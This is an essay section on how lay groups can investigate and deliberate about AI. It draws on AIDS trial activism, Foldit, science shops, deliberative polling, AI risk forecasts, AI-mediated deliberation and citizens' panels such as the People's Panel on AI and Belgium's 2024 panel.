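The activists who changed American AIDS trials in the late 1980s also had a personal stake, but much of their influence came from learning the science. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they often started with the plan for a single trial and worked backwards to learn how the drug acted, the biology of the virus and the rules for approving medicines. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members of the protest group ACT UP. One virologist recalled that a medical student would have been punished for a talk as bad as Harrington's first one to researchers, but said he had since become an important contributor.

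One of the activists' main targets was the rules on who could join a trial. Researchers wanted uniform groups of patients, so they often excluded people who had taken other drugs. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind, could not join a trial of a drug he hoped would save his sight because he had already tried a different one. The activists pointed out that some patients were lying to get into trials, or secretly taking other medicines once enrolled, so rules meant to produce clean data were having the opposite effect. Trial designers needed this information, and patients were well placed to provide it.

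The activists drew on an existing alternative. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, had distinguished "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones that resemble ordinary medical practice. The activists argued for pragmatic trials, with support from some doctors and statisticians. They won broader entry rules, more varied groups of patients and permission for participants to take other medicines. Some of them became voting members of the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug research.

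Good arguments alone were probably not enough. Demonstrations at two federal agencies each drew more than 1,000 people, and researchers could not run trials unless patients enrolled and followed the rules. AI companies seldom depend on a small group in this way. A hospital or warehouse trying out a new system is closer to that position, because it needs its staff to use the system. Members who work there may get a hearing that the developer would never give them.

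Epstein notes that the activist leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men from communities that included many doctors and scientists. As they learned more, a gap opened between the "lay expert" activists and everyone else, and some leaders came to support the stricter trials they had once attacked. A study group that trains its members should expect some of them to become lay experts too. They will then be better at checking technical work but worse guides to what an untrained person would think.

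### Foldit

Players of the online game Foldit need neither a personal stake nor a scientific education. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and players bend a model of the chain on screen to get a better score. The idea came partly from volunteers. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that people who had lent his project their home computers watched the folding on their screen savers and wrote in to say they could do better.

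In 2011, players of the online game Foldit helped solve the structure of a protein from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the scientists had tried the available programs without success. Players then produced more than a million models, one of which was good enough for software to solve the structure. The scientists had made the protein, grown the crystals and collected the X-ray data, and they refined the result afterwards, so the players supplied one missing step. In a later contest, described in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, a team of players built a more accurate structure than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs.

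Automatic scoring made all this possible. Players find out at once whether a change has helped, and scientists can sort huge numbers of entries without reading them. But players improve what the score rewards. Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, gave players 58 poor-quality structures from a public database and received about 80,000 solutions to each. Starting from the best solution improved overall quality in 43 cases, largely because the models became more physically plausible. The fit to the experimental data changed significantly in only eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four.

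A few questions about AI allow a similar check. Anyone with a list of licensed medicines can tell whether a chatbot has recommended a medicine that does not exist. On questions without such a check, a group that scored arguments by popularity would mostly learn which arguments its members liked.

### Audits and volunteer research on AI

The conditions that helped in Woburn are most likely to hold when a harm has already happened and the people affected can find one another. In a community audit, people affected by a system pool their records, or give it test cases, to find out how it treats them. Workers for the American delivery app Shipt pooled their records in 2020, after the company changed how it calculated their pay. They sent in screenshots of their earnings, and a researcher at MIT built a tool to compare them. The results suggested that a large minority had taken a pay cut. As in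 Woburn, an expert provided the method for analyzing data that the affected people already had.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, can help a group find similar cases elsewhere. They cannot supply the missing baseline, because the number of reports depends on press attention as well as how much harm occurs.

Volunteer research groups have mostly attracted would-be specialists. Theomachia Labs, a recent example, hopes to recruit from the many people whom AI safety fellowships turn away, and also wants organisers and fundraisers. Its founder planned to be very selective about research topics but much less so about people. At its launch it had between five and ten organisers and had not begun any research. Like the forum proposals, it started from a conclusion: it had already decided that technical safety work would fail by default and that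 it should help build the case for a global pause. By 2024, former participants in AI Safety Camp, an older volunteer programme, had founded 10 organisations and got 43 jobs in the field, but these career outcomes are weak evidence of the quality of the research.

Everyone has a stake in loss of control and extinction, but there are no local data on these risks and no automatic way to score work on them. Non-experts can still do useful work with documents. They could go through the safety commitments published by the largest AI companies and ask, for each one, whether an outsider could tell if the company had broken it. This work requires careful reading and a specialist to correct mistakes, but it doesn't require a laboratory.

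### Science shops

Residents and community organisations in the Netherlands that lack the means to investigate a question themselves may be able to take it to a science shop, a university office that handles such requests. *Science shops* (Mulder, 2025) describes the system at the University of Groningen, which has had such offices since 1979. Coordinators help a group sharpen its question, and they check whether existing research already answers it. If it doesn't, they find a supervisor and a course or thesis that suits the question, sometimes after splitting it up or adding a theoretical part. Students usually do the research for credit, normally at no charge to the group, and the coordinators help the group use the results.

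At Groningen, 11 people share the equivalent of 3.5 full-time jobs, and about 150 students work on around 100 questions a year. Assuming 220 working days in a full-time year, that is roughly eight days of staff time per question, on top of the students' and supervisors' time. One doctoral study found that official models of wind turbine noise at night were wrong, and policy changed after five years. Philosophy students have also worked with a regional newspaper on concerns about algorithms that select the news. The University of Groningen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes more modest projects, such as a brochure that philosophy students designed to help visitors pay more attention to a nature reserve.

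Coordinators can also notice when a group has brought the wrong kind of question. A staff member in the University of Groningen's *Science shops bridging the gap between university and society* (2022) explains that the problem sometimes turns out to be a conflict of values. For instance, parents who ask whether an AI tutor is accurate may really disagree about whether children should learn from a machine. Wageningen University & Research's *Citizen science projects* describes help with finding and interpreting existing research, which may be what a group studying AI needs most often.

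Projects must fit into a degree, and those unlikely to teach students much or lead to a publication may need outside money. Science shops are not available everywhere, and Utrecht University's *Erik van Sebille on Science Shops* discusses them in the past tense. A think tank that handed all its questions to a university would also become the university's client. It could avoid this by collecting the cases itself and asking students to analyse them.

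### A worked example

Twelve people who meet every week for three months cannot work out whether AI is dangerous in general, so they have to decide which AI they mean, what harm, to whom, and compared with what. If several of them rent their homes, they might ask how often free chatbots give tenants in their town advice about eviction that would leave them worse off, and whether this happens often enough for the public library to warn people. The question combines a technical fact, local experience and a value judgement, and requires no forecast.

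| Weeks | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Collect 40 questions that tenants have really asked; interview ten tenants who have used a chatbot for advice | Members, through a tenants' group and an advice centre |
| 4–5 | Write the correct answers and define a harmful mistake | A housing adviser, with members |
| 6–7 | Put each question to three chatbots twice; look each one up on the government's website and write down an answer | Members who have not seen the correct answers |
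| 8–10 | Score all 280 answers, with two readers for each | Members; the adviser checks every answer they mark as harmful and a sample of the rest |
| 11–12 | Decide whether to recommend a warning, and write the report | Members |

Each member would score about 47 answers without knowing where they came from, which would take around eight hours at ten minutes an answer. Defining a harmful mistake before the test avoids the suspicion that the group chose its categories to fit the results, one of MacMahon's complaints about Woburn. The website answers provide a baseline, since a chatbot that misleads tenants 10% of the time might still be an improvement if people who look up the rules themselves go wrong 20% of the time. Any member in a dispute with a landlord should leave the interviews to someone else.

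If 12 of one chatbot's 80 answers were harmful, the rate would be 15%, with a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points, so the group could not rank chatbots with similar results. It could publish a short report and a spreadsheet of every question, answer and score so that other people could repeat the test on newer models. The housing adviser can tell the members whether a chatbot got a notice period wrong, but the members have to decide for themselves how many such mistakes would justify a warning. They should print the reasons of anyone who disagreed.

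## How a lay group learns and reaches a judgement

Once the twelve people in the tenants' example have scored their 280 answers, they still have to decide whether the library should warn anyone. A larger question, such as whether the government should be able to block the release of an AI model it considers dangerous, needs more of a procedure. Members would have to learn what such models can do, hear from people who disagree about the danger, and settle on an answer they could defend to their neighbours. Nearly all the evidence on how lay people do this comes from sessions that councils, universities or companies organised and paid for.

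### From the question to the verdict

The London Borough of Camden went through all the steps in public between September 2025 and March 2026, when it held an online conversation about adult social care. This was the first trial of a participation model called Waves, and Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) is an unusually candid account of it. More than 1,200 residents answered an opening question. A panel of 41, drawn by lot from among them, then heard from experts and discussed the answers. Over 550 residents commented on the interim results, and 30 of the panel came back to write the conclusions.

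A group first has to frame its question. Camden asked what would matter most if you or someone you love needed care. Anyone can answer that, but the answers are mainly aims that few people oppose, such as choice, affordability and safety, and the panel had to face the trade-offs later. With AI, the wording can decide the result. A group that asks "How should the government stop dangerous releases?" has already assumed that it should. It could instead ask "Should the government be able to block a release, and on what evidence?", which people can answer with a no. A group can guard against slanted wording by showing the draft question to someone on each side before adopting it.

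Organisers have the most power over a panel through its briefings and witnesses. In Camden, a board of policy experts and council staff, chaired by the councillor responsible for adult social care, reviewed what the panel would hear. Three of the six named expert speakers also sat on the board. Nothing suggests that they abused this, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but people who help decide which evidence is adequate should preferably not present it. Afterwards, 97% of panel members agreed they had had enough information, but asking them would not have exposed a problem, because people cannot notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard of it.

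The choice of witnesses matters even more for AI because informed people disagree so widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 specialists and forecasters, in which the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An organiser who knew only concerned researchers could invite one who said 10% and another who said 30%, and sincerely believe the debate was balanced. It would be safer to let each camp nominate its own witness and check the other's briefing, and to print any complaints the organisers rejected.

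Members can then write their questions in small groups before the experts arrive and put the same questions to both sides. A good question to ask is what each expert would expect to see by 2030 if the other were right. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration searched for this kind of question, and neither side moved far towards the other's view. A lay group can therefore learn what the experts disagree about, but it will not settle the dispute in an afternoon. A chair who picks the questions can spoil this step by sparing one expert the difficult ones.

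Participants then discuss in small groups, usually with a facilitator who keeps time and encourages people to speak. Facilitators can also steer the discussion by writing some remarks on the flipchart and leaving others out.

Whoever merges a group's ideas into a draft has power over the result. Camden's panel brainstormed 142 actions, which the project team condensed to 71 before the panel voted on them. Camden Council's companion report, *We Care* (2026), lists bringing more care in-house as the top choice. The council warned against reading much into the ranking, because members had discussed the ideas in a hurry, some of the ideas were already happening and others needed national reform. One panellist had already asked, "We have a wish list, but how can the wishes be fulfilled?"

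The panel's final sessions used a better format. In each statement, residents specified what they expected and from whom, why it mattered, and how they would know it had happened. A group studying AI could copy this format. "The government should regulate AI" would not fit it, because the statement includes no way to tell whether the government had succeeded.

Before the final vote, the panel set the threshold for consensus at 73%, or 22 of its 30 members. A group that picks its threshold after seeing the votes can turn almost any result into a consensus. Support ranged from 83 to 97%, so about five people probably disagreed in the least popular area. Dissenters also need space for a minority report, where they could help readers by stating whether they reject a fact, a forecast or a value judgement.

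### Why a majority might be right

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority vote. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each member of the group has the same chance of being right and that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. If each member's chance of being right is above 50%, a majority is more reliable than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

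If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The table gives results for larger groups and for cases where the conditions fail.

| Members | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but one briefing in five misleads everybody |
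|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 52% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 78% |

If each member is less than 50% likely to be right, adding members makes the group's judgement worse, and a large group is almost certain to adopt the common mistake. A lay group could easily be in this position on a technical question where the obvious answer is wrong.

The last column matters more in practice. If the briefing misleads everybody one time in five, the majority will be wrong at least that often, so accuracy cannot pass 80% however many people vote. Recruiting another thousand members would add at most two percentage points, whereas improving the briefing could add up to twenty. A simple precaution is to give each half of the members a briefing by a different author. If each briefing misleads one time in five, independently of the other, both will mislead only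 one time in 25. When only one does, the two halves will usually vote so differently that somebody will ask why.

Discussion also weakens independence, since people influence one another. Members can preserve some of it by writing down their own answers before anyone speaks. The theorem doesn't apply to pure value judgements, which have no correct answer for a majority to find.

### The argument from diversity

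In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page gave a different reason to trust a mixed group. In their model, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one is the best. A problem solver starts from any solution, moves to one at least as good and stops there. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

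Hong and Page's three main assumptions are that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, that for every solution short of the best, at least one kind of solver can improve on it, and that one kind of solver has the highest average score. They prove that if you draw a large enough pool of solvers at random, there is a team size at which a randomly drawn team beats an equally large team of the pool's highest scorers.

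The proof works because a very large pool contains many copies of the top solver, so a team of the highest scorers consists of identical people who get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team includes every kind of solver, so someone can always make progress when the others are stuck.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, built on this result in *Democratic Reason* (2012). She argues that nobody knows in advance which perspectives will help answer a political question, so including many people is the safest way to get them. When not everyone can deliberate together, she favours choosing participants by lottery.

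In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem, without its notation, amounts to little more than the claim that a team that always includes someone who can improve the answer will beat copies of one person who sometimes cannot. The result follows from the assumptions, and nothing in the mathematics shows that human groups meet them. Thompson seems right, which leaves Landemore with an empirical claim to defend. Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* (2021), adds that diversity brings diminishing returns as problems grow in scope and complexity.

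For a group studying AI, the model's doubtful assumption is an unstated one, that everyone recognises an improvement when they see it. Foldit's players had automatic scores to show them whether a change was an improvement. Few questions about AI can be scored that way, and the person with the better plan to prevent loss of control may not be able to convince the others.

### What discussion does to opinions

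James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to measure what people would think if they had time to learn. Researchers survey a random sample and invite its members to a weekend of small-group discussions and question sessions with opposing experts. Participants receive a briefing vetted by an advisory committee whose members represent different sides of the issue. The researchers then repeat the survey. Participants draft nothing and do not have to agree.

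Participants usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards, and their opinions can change a great deal. At a 1994 poll on crime in Manchester, the share of the roughly 300 participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38%. America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Texas for four days in 2019, while 844 others answered the same surveys at home. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40%. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and that the people at home changed much less.

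A weekend like this combines discussion with reading, travel, attention and company, so it is hard to know which of these caused the change. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) partly separated the effect of discussion from the others in an experiment near New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants first discussed an airport expansion and the other half started with sharing tax revenue between towns, so after one round each half served as a comparison for the other. Discussion barely changed opinions about the airport, which local people had argued over for years, but it changed opinions much more about revenue sharing, which hardly anyone had thought about.

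Most people have thought more about local airports than about losing control of AI. If AI resembles revenue sharing in this respect, a panel's views will change a lot. Whether that is encouraging or worrying depends on the quality of the briefing.

Discussion among people who already agree can instead make their views more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment that put about sixty Coloradans into small groups, either all from liberal Boulder or all from conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for 15 minutes each. The liberals became more liberal on average and the conservatives more conservative, even when they recorded their views privately afterwards. The largest shift was in the conservatives' support for the treaty, which fell from about 5 to about 3 on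 a ten-point scale. Psychologists call this group polarisation. The usual explanations are that members hear mostly arguments for their own side, and that they want to look like good members of the group.

These groups had no balanced briefing, no opposing witness and no facilitator. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) describes a Finnish experiment in which like-minded groups grew more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they followed discussion rules under a facilitator. A commons think tank's open membership will probably attract people who already fear AI. Left to talk among themselves, they are more likely to resemble the Colorado groups than a deliberative poll. Facilitation and an opposing witness cost much less than a lottery, and a group that cannot afford a lottery needs them more.

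### Whose reasons count

Lynn Sanders, a political scientist, argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that equal seats in a discussion do not give people equal influence. Research on American juries had shown that men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to become foreman. Her deeper objection was that people with more education have practice in making calm, general arguments, and that listeners take these more seriously than a story or an angry complaint, even when the story contains the better information. She proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own situation without having to argue for a shared conclusion.

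A care worker might tell a panel on AI that a scheduling system sends her across town with no time to eat, and a retired engineer might then explain what optimisation means. Most groups would probably write down the engineer's point.

Voting rules also affect who speaks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, assigned people to 94 groups of five with different numbers of women and different decision rules. Women spoke far less than an equal share of the time when they were heavily outnumbered and the group decided by majority. Requiring unanimity largely removed the gap, presumably because the men then needed the women's agreement. A high voting threshold may therefore encourage quiet members to speak before the vote.

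The Waves trial in Camden tried using fewer facilitators, because paying one for every small group limits how many people can take part. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank leading the trial, describes how trained facilitators ran part of the conversation and participants managed the rest themselves on an audio platform that prompted anyone who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83 and 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their views in the sessions with self-facilitation, though one reported that two people in a group "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous.

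People who have the chance to speak may not take it, so a group should count who speaks as well as ask whether people felt able to. A facilitator can invite each person to speak in turn before opening the discussion, and ask for experiences before opinions. This doesn't guarantee that the others will give what they hear its proper weight, but the group can at least check whether the care worker's point is in the draft.

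### Lay and expert forecasts of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys three groups about the future of AI: specialists, members of the American public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The May and June 2026 round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The table also draws on the previous round, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

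| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of such an event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Share expecting AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Median year when AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The public was less worried than the experts about a large accident but also less hopeful about AI in general. These views fit together because the public expects slower progress, and weaker systems would do less harm and less good. A lay group that thinks AI is overrated may therefore underestimate the danger.

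Earlier forecasts give some idea of whom to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that a comparison sample of educated members of the public scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

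Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Something similar happened in spring 2026, when all three groups expected AI to manage software tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours, at 80% success, by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

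In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. A lay group therefore cannot choose between the estimates of 20% and 0.12% by asking who has the better record. It can use the median of many forecasts instead of a favourite expert's number, since taking the median improved accuracy considerably in the tournament.

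In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Members deciding whether the government should be able to block a release could ask whether they would want that power at 10%, at 2% and at 0.1%. If they would want it in all three cases, they can stop arguing about the forecast. If their answer changes between 2% and 10%, it depends on the speed of progress, and they can say so in the report.

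AI systems can now help with ordinary forecasts. *AI-augmented predictions* reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions, and those with a strong AI assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one. On ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting accuracy, the best specialised AI scores 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8, according to Harford's *AI Can Predict the Future. Should We Let It?*, a column published in Arabic. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professional forecasters still finished slightly ahead of the best bots in a summer 2026 contest, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

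A volunteer group can get a good forecast of something like next year's fraud losses almost for free. The question about blocking releases is harder because it is conditional. The group has to compare what would happen if the government had this power with what would happen if it did not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. A group should also be careful about relying on AI companies' products to estimate the danger of AI.

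### When software mediates

Organisers also use AI in the discussion itself. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine kinds of tool, including translation, facilitation and "sense-making", which means grouping and summarising large amounts of text. Translation is perhaps the easiest to recommend, because it lets people take part who would otherwise be excluded.

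The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested on several thousand people in Britain (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms, and the system revises the statement.

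Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers measured approval and agreement, but a group can also approve of and agree on a mistaken statement. Members wrote to the machine and not to one another, so nobody had to answer another member's questions.

AI tools worked less well in Camden. The survey platform Remesh could predict which ideas people would agree on, but the council did not use that feature because the provider had not resolved the council's technical questions. The audio platform, PSi, put the 71 ideas through four rounds of ten-minute discussions and dropped the least popular each time, so members may never have discussed some of them. PSi also still needed human facilitators. Hardly any members used KnowMore, a chatbot that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted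 documents. Some said they had no time for it, and others did not find it useful. The panel went back to Zoom for its final sessions.

The panel nevertheless produced usable conclusions, and 83% of its members felt their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. Some said they could only take part because the sessions were online. Video calls, expert speakers and human facilitators seem to have contributed more to these results than AI did. Most of Camden's measures are participants' own ratings, with no comparison group, so the trial cannot show whether meeting in person would have worked better.

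### When software speaks for people

A more radical idea is to send an AI agent to the discussion in each person's place. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 Americans in a study that involved Google DeepMind. Participants divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic, such as privacy, in three ways. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

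Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. On this ten-point comparison, agents recovered only about half of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly (0.8 points out of 1.5). The headline figures are 68% of the gap in satisfaction, which matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

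No participant discussed anything with another human, so the study cannot show how agents compare with a citizens' panel. People split evenly when the researchers asked them to imagine that comparison.

Anthis and colleagues also ran almost 6,000 discussions among agents representing invented people, to see what gave an agent influence. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the represented person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 each, the differences add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the match is 80 out of 100.

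Agents got better results for the people they represented when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Speaking later also helped. The choice of model mattered too, with Claude the most influential of five and Mistral the least. Sanders's complaint about human groups therefore also applies to agents, because a confident user who tells an agent to be long-winded and stubborn will get more than a polite one who accepts the default settings. Most participants (80%) were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

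In an earlier version, the agents wrote policies in ordinary language and agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets partly to create some disagreement. Quick agreement is a poor sign on a subject as divisive as AI, and a group relying on such agents might never discover what its members disagree about.

People also lose the chance to change their minds when an agent takes part for them. Participants shifted their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 after an agent had done it for them. The difference may be small because everybody had only a short session with machines. Some felt they had no agency, and one felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Harford makes a related point about forecasting, that a person who has a machine write an essay misses the thinking that goes into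 it. Missing that thinking would be a serious loss for members of a commons think tank, who are supposed to understand their findings well enough to explain them to others.

Agents make more sense when people would otherwise not participate at all, as with a night-shift worker who cannot attend, or when collecting comments from hundreds of people before a panel meets. Even then, somebody has to check the AI's summary. Reber (2025) notes in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that researchers know much better how to evaluate a translation than a synthesis of a political debate meant to reflect every opinion. Until researchers have a good test for such syntheses, a group could show each member the AI's draft beside their original comment and ask what is missing.

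## What citizens' panels on AI have produced

Universities, nonprofits, a government and several AI companies have asked members of the public what should happen with AI. Some exercises involved a few minutes of online voting, while one took three weekends in Brussels. An institution or a professional team started each of them, so they are only indirect evidence about groups that organise themselves.

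### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government hosted its AI Safety Summit, which concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. Connected by Data, a nonprofit that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, convened the People's Panel on AI alongside it. The Sortition Foundation, which organises lotteries for such panels, picked 11 people at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions and familiarity with AI. They included carers, civil servants and retired engineers.

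Over four days the members attended sessions of the AI Fringe, spoke with experts, tried out AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. Connected by Data asked them to compare what they had learned with their hopes, to imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI, and to make recommendations. They made seven:

- a global governing body that includes citizens and the Global South
- a British system of governance with citizens at its centre
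- public education about AI
- training for people whose work will change
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on
- inclusive collaboration on a vision of life with AI
- transparency, for example through a kind of flight recorder for AI models, whose contents companies would share when something went wrong

Three of the seven call for more public involvement, which is unsurprising because the organisers had asked about it.

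Tennison and Davies, who led the project, report in *Let's give people power over AI* that members were mostly fearful at first and became more hopeful as they learned what the tools could not do. For instance, ChatGPT could not tell them that day's weather because its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Chatbots now look up such information, so one of the limits that reassured the panel is gone. Trying current products is a good way to learn about current harms, but it can mislead people about later systems.

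Afterwards, Connected by Data (2024) put the recommendations into a two-page brief for a conference held by techUK, a technology trade body. Several panel members joined discussions about AI in education, and one spoke at a regional conference at a school in Truro. According to UKAIRS, a British research symposium, a project called Public Voices in AI later worked with the panel. None of this obliged the government to reply, but it does show that a panel can continue after its final session if someone keeps finding work for it, which is encouraging for a standing body.

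### The Belgian panel of 2024

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, used the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024 to organise a panel of 60 people on AI. The ministry chose the subject because AI had become so widely discussed. The consultancy Missions Publiques and two other firms ran the sessions.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that the organisers sent 16,200 letters, half of them to people in less favourable economic circumstances, and that 1,170 people signed up. The organisers then filled the seats by a draw with quotas. Only ten members had no more than a lower secondary education, although the quota called for about 13. Each member received €320 for the three weekends, and only three members dropped out.

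The ministry asked the panel how it saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities this involved, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members could choose their own topics within these questions. Their nine messages covered work, education, the economic system, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and the role of humans in automated decisions. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested that a robot tax might pay for retraining. They called monopolies in AI unsustainable and a possible danger to democracy. They also wanted Europe to invest more and decide faster to compete.

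Members filled in the same questionnaire before and after the panel, with answers from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The employment score is hard to reconcile with the same people's message on work, in which they warned of lost pay, rising unemployment and less money for social security. They may have come to see these as problems that governments could prevent, but the questionnaire results don't show whether they did.

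The organisers took the figures to confirm that panels transform their members. Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the sessions, give reasons for doubt in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. A suggested reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and by a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. A moderator interrupted a member who had remarked that speakers on AI in war often mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians.

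Most seriously, the organisers thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise in trust came from learning about AI in general and how much from the particular experts who spoke.

Petit and Oleart also argue that the panel's conclusions largely matched existing European policy, which emphasises investment and partnerships with industry. This is true of much of the text, but the robot tax and the attack on monopolies fit it badly. The Belgian announcement published by Press Club Brussels also pointed to a gap between the panel and the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, because members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment went further than the law. Petit and Oleart's evidence about how the organisers steered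 the discussion is stronger than their claim about the panel's conclusions.

The panel first met in February 2024, too late to affect the AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on in December 2023. The organisers instead meant the panel's messages to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. They presented the results at a ceremony on 25 May 2024, where the Belgian government, European institutions, companies and civil society responded. The members put four points at the front of the report, one of which was that somebody should follow up their work.

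### Two panels from universities

A much smaller panel in the north of England did something closer to an audit. From July 2022, Manchester Metropolitan University held roadshows about AI in Salford and Stockport, aimed particularly at communities usually left out of discussions about technology. It recruited nine residents there, who had two days of training on data, AI and ethics. Over four sessions, businesses and researchers then pitched products or ideas to the panel and answered its questions.

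This format would suit a commons think tank. Nine people can examine one product in an afternoon with the developer there to answer questions, and the group can reuse its training on the next product. But the format depends on developers volunteering, which the least careful ones are least likely to do.

In 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, convened a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva and the association Demoscan. Members met in person for four full days and wrote proposals for politicians and the wider community. The organisers had surveyed the region's residents beforehand, so readers of the AI Center's report, *AI, good servant, bad master*, can compare the assembly's proposals with public opinion. According to the report, people used AI heavily but worried about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

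### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

The Collective Intelligence Project began running what it calls alignment assemblies in 2023, to find out how public input could shape AI. The project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* announced the best known of them. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written statement of how they should behave, and its staff had written the version then in use. The two organisations wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote one.

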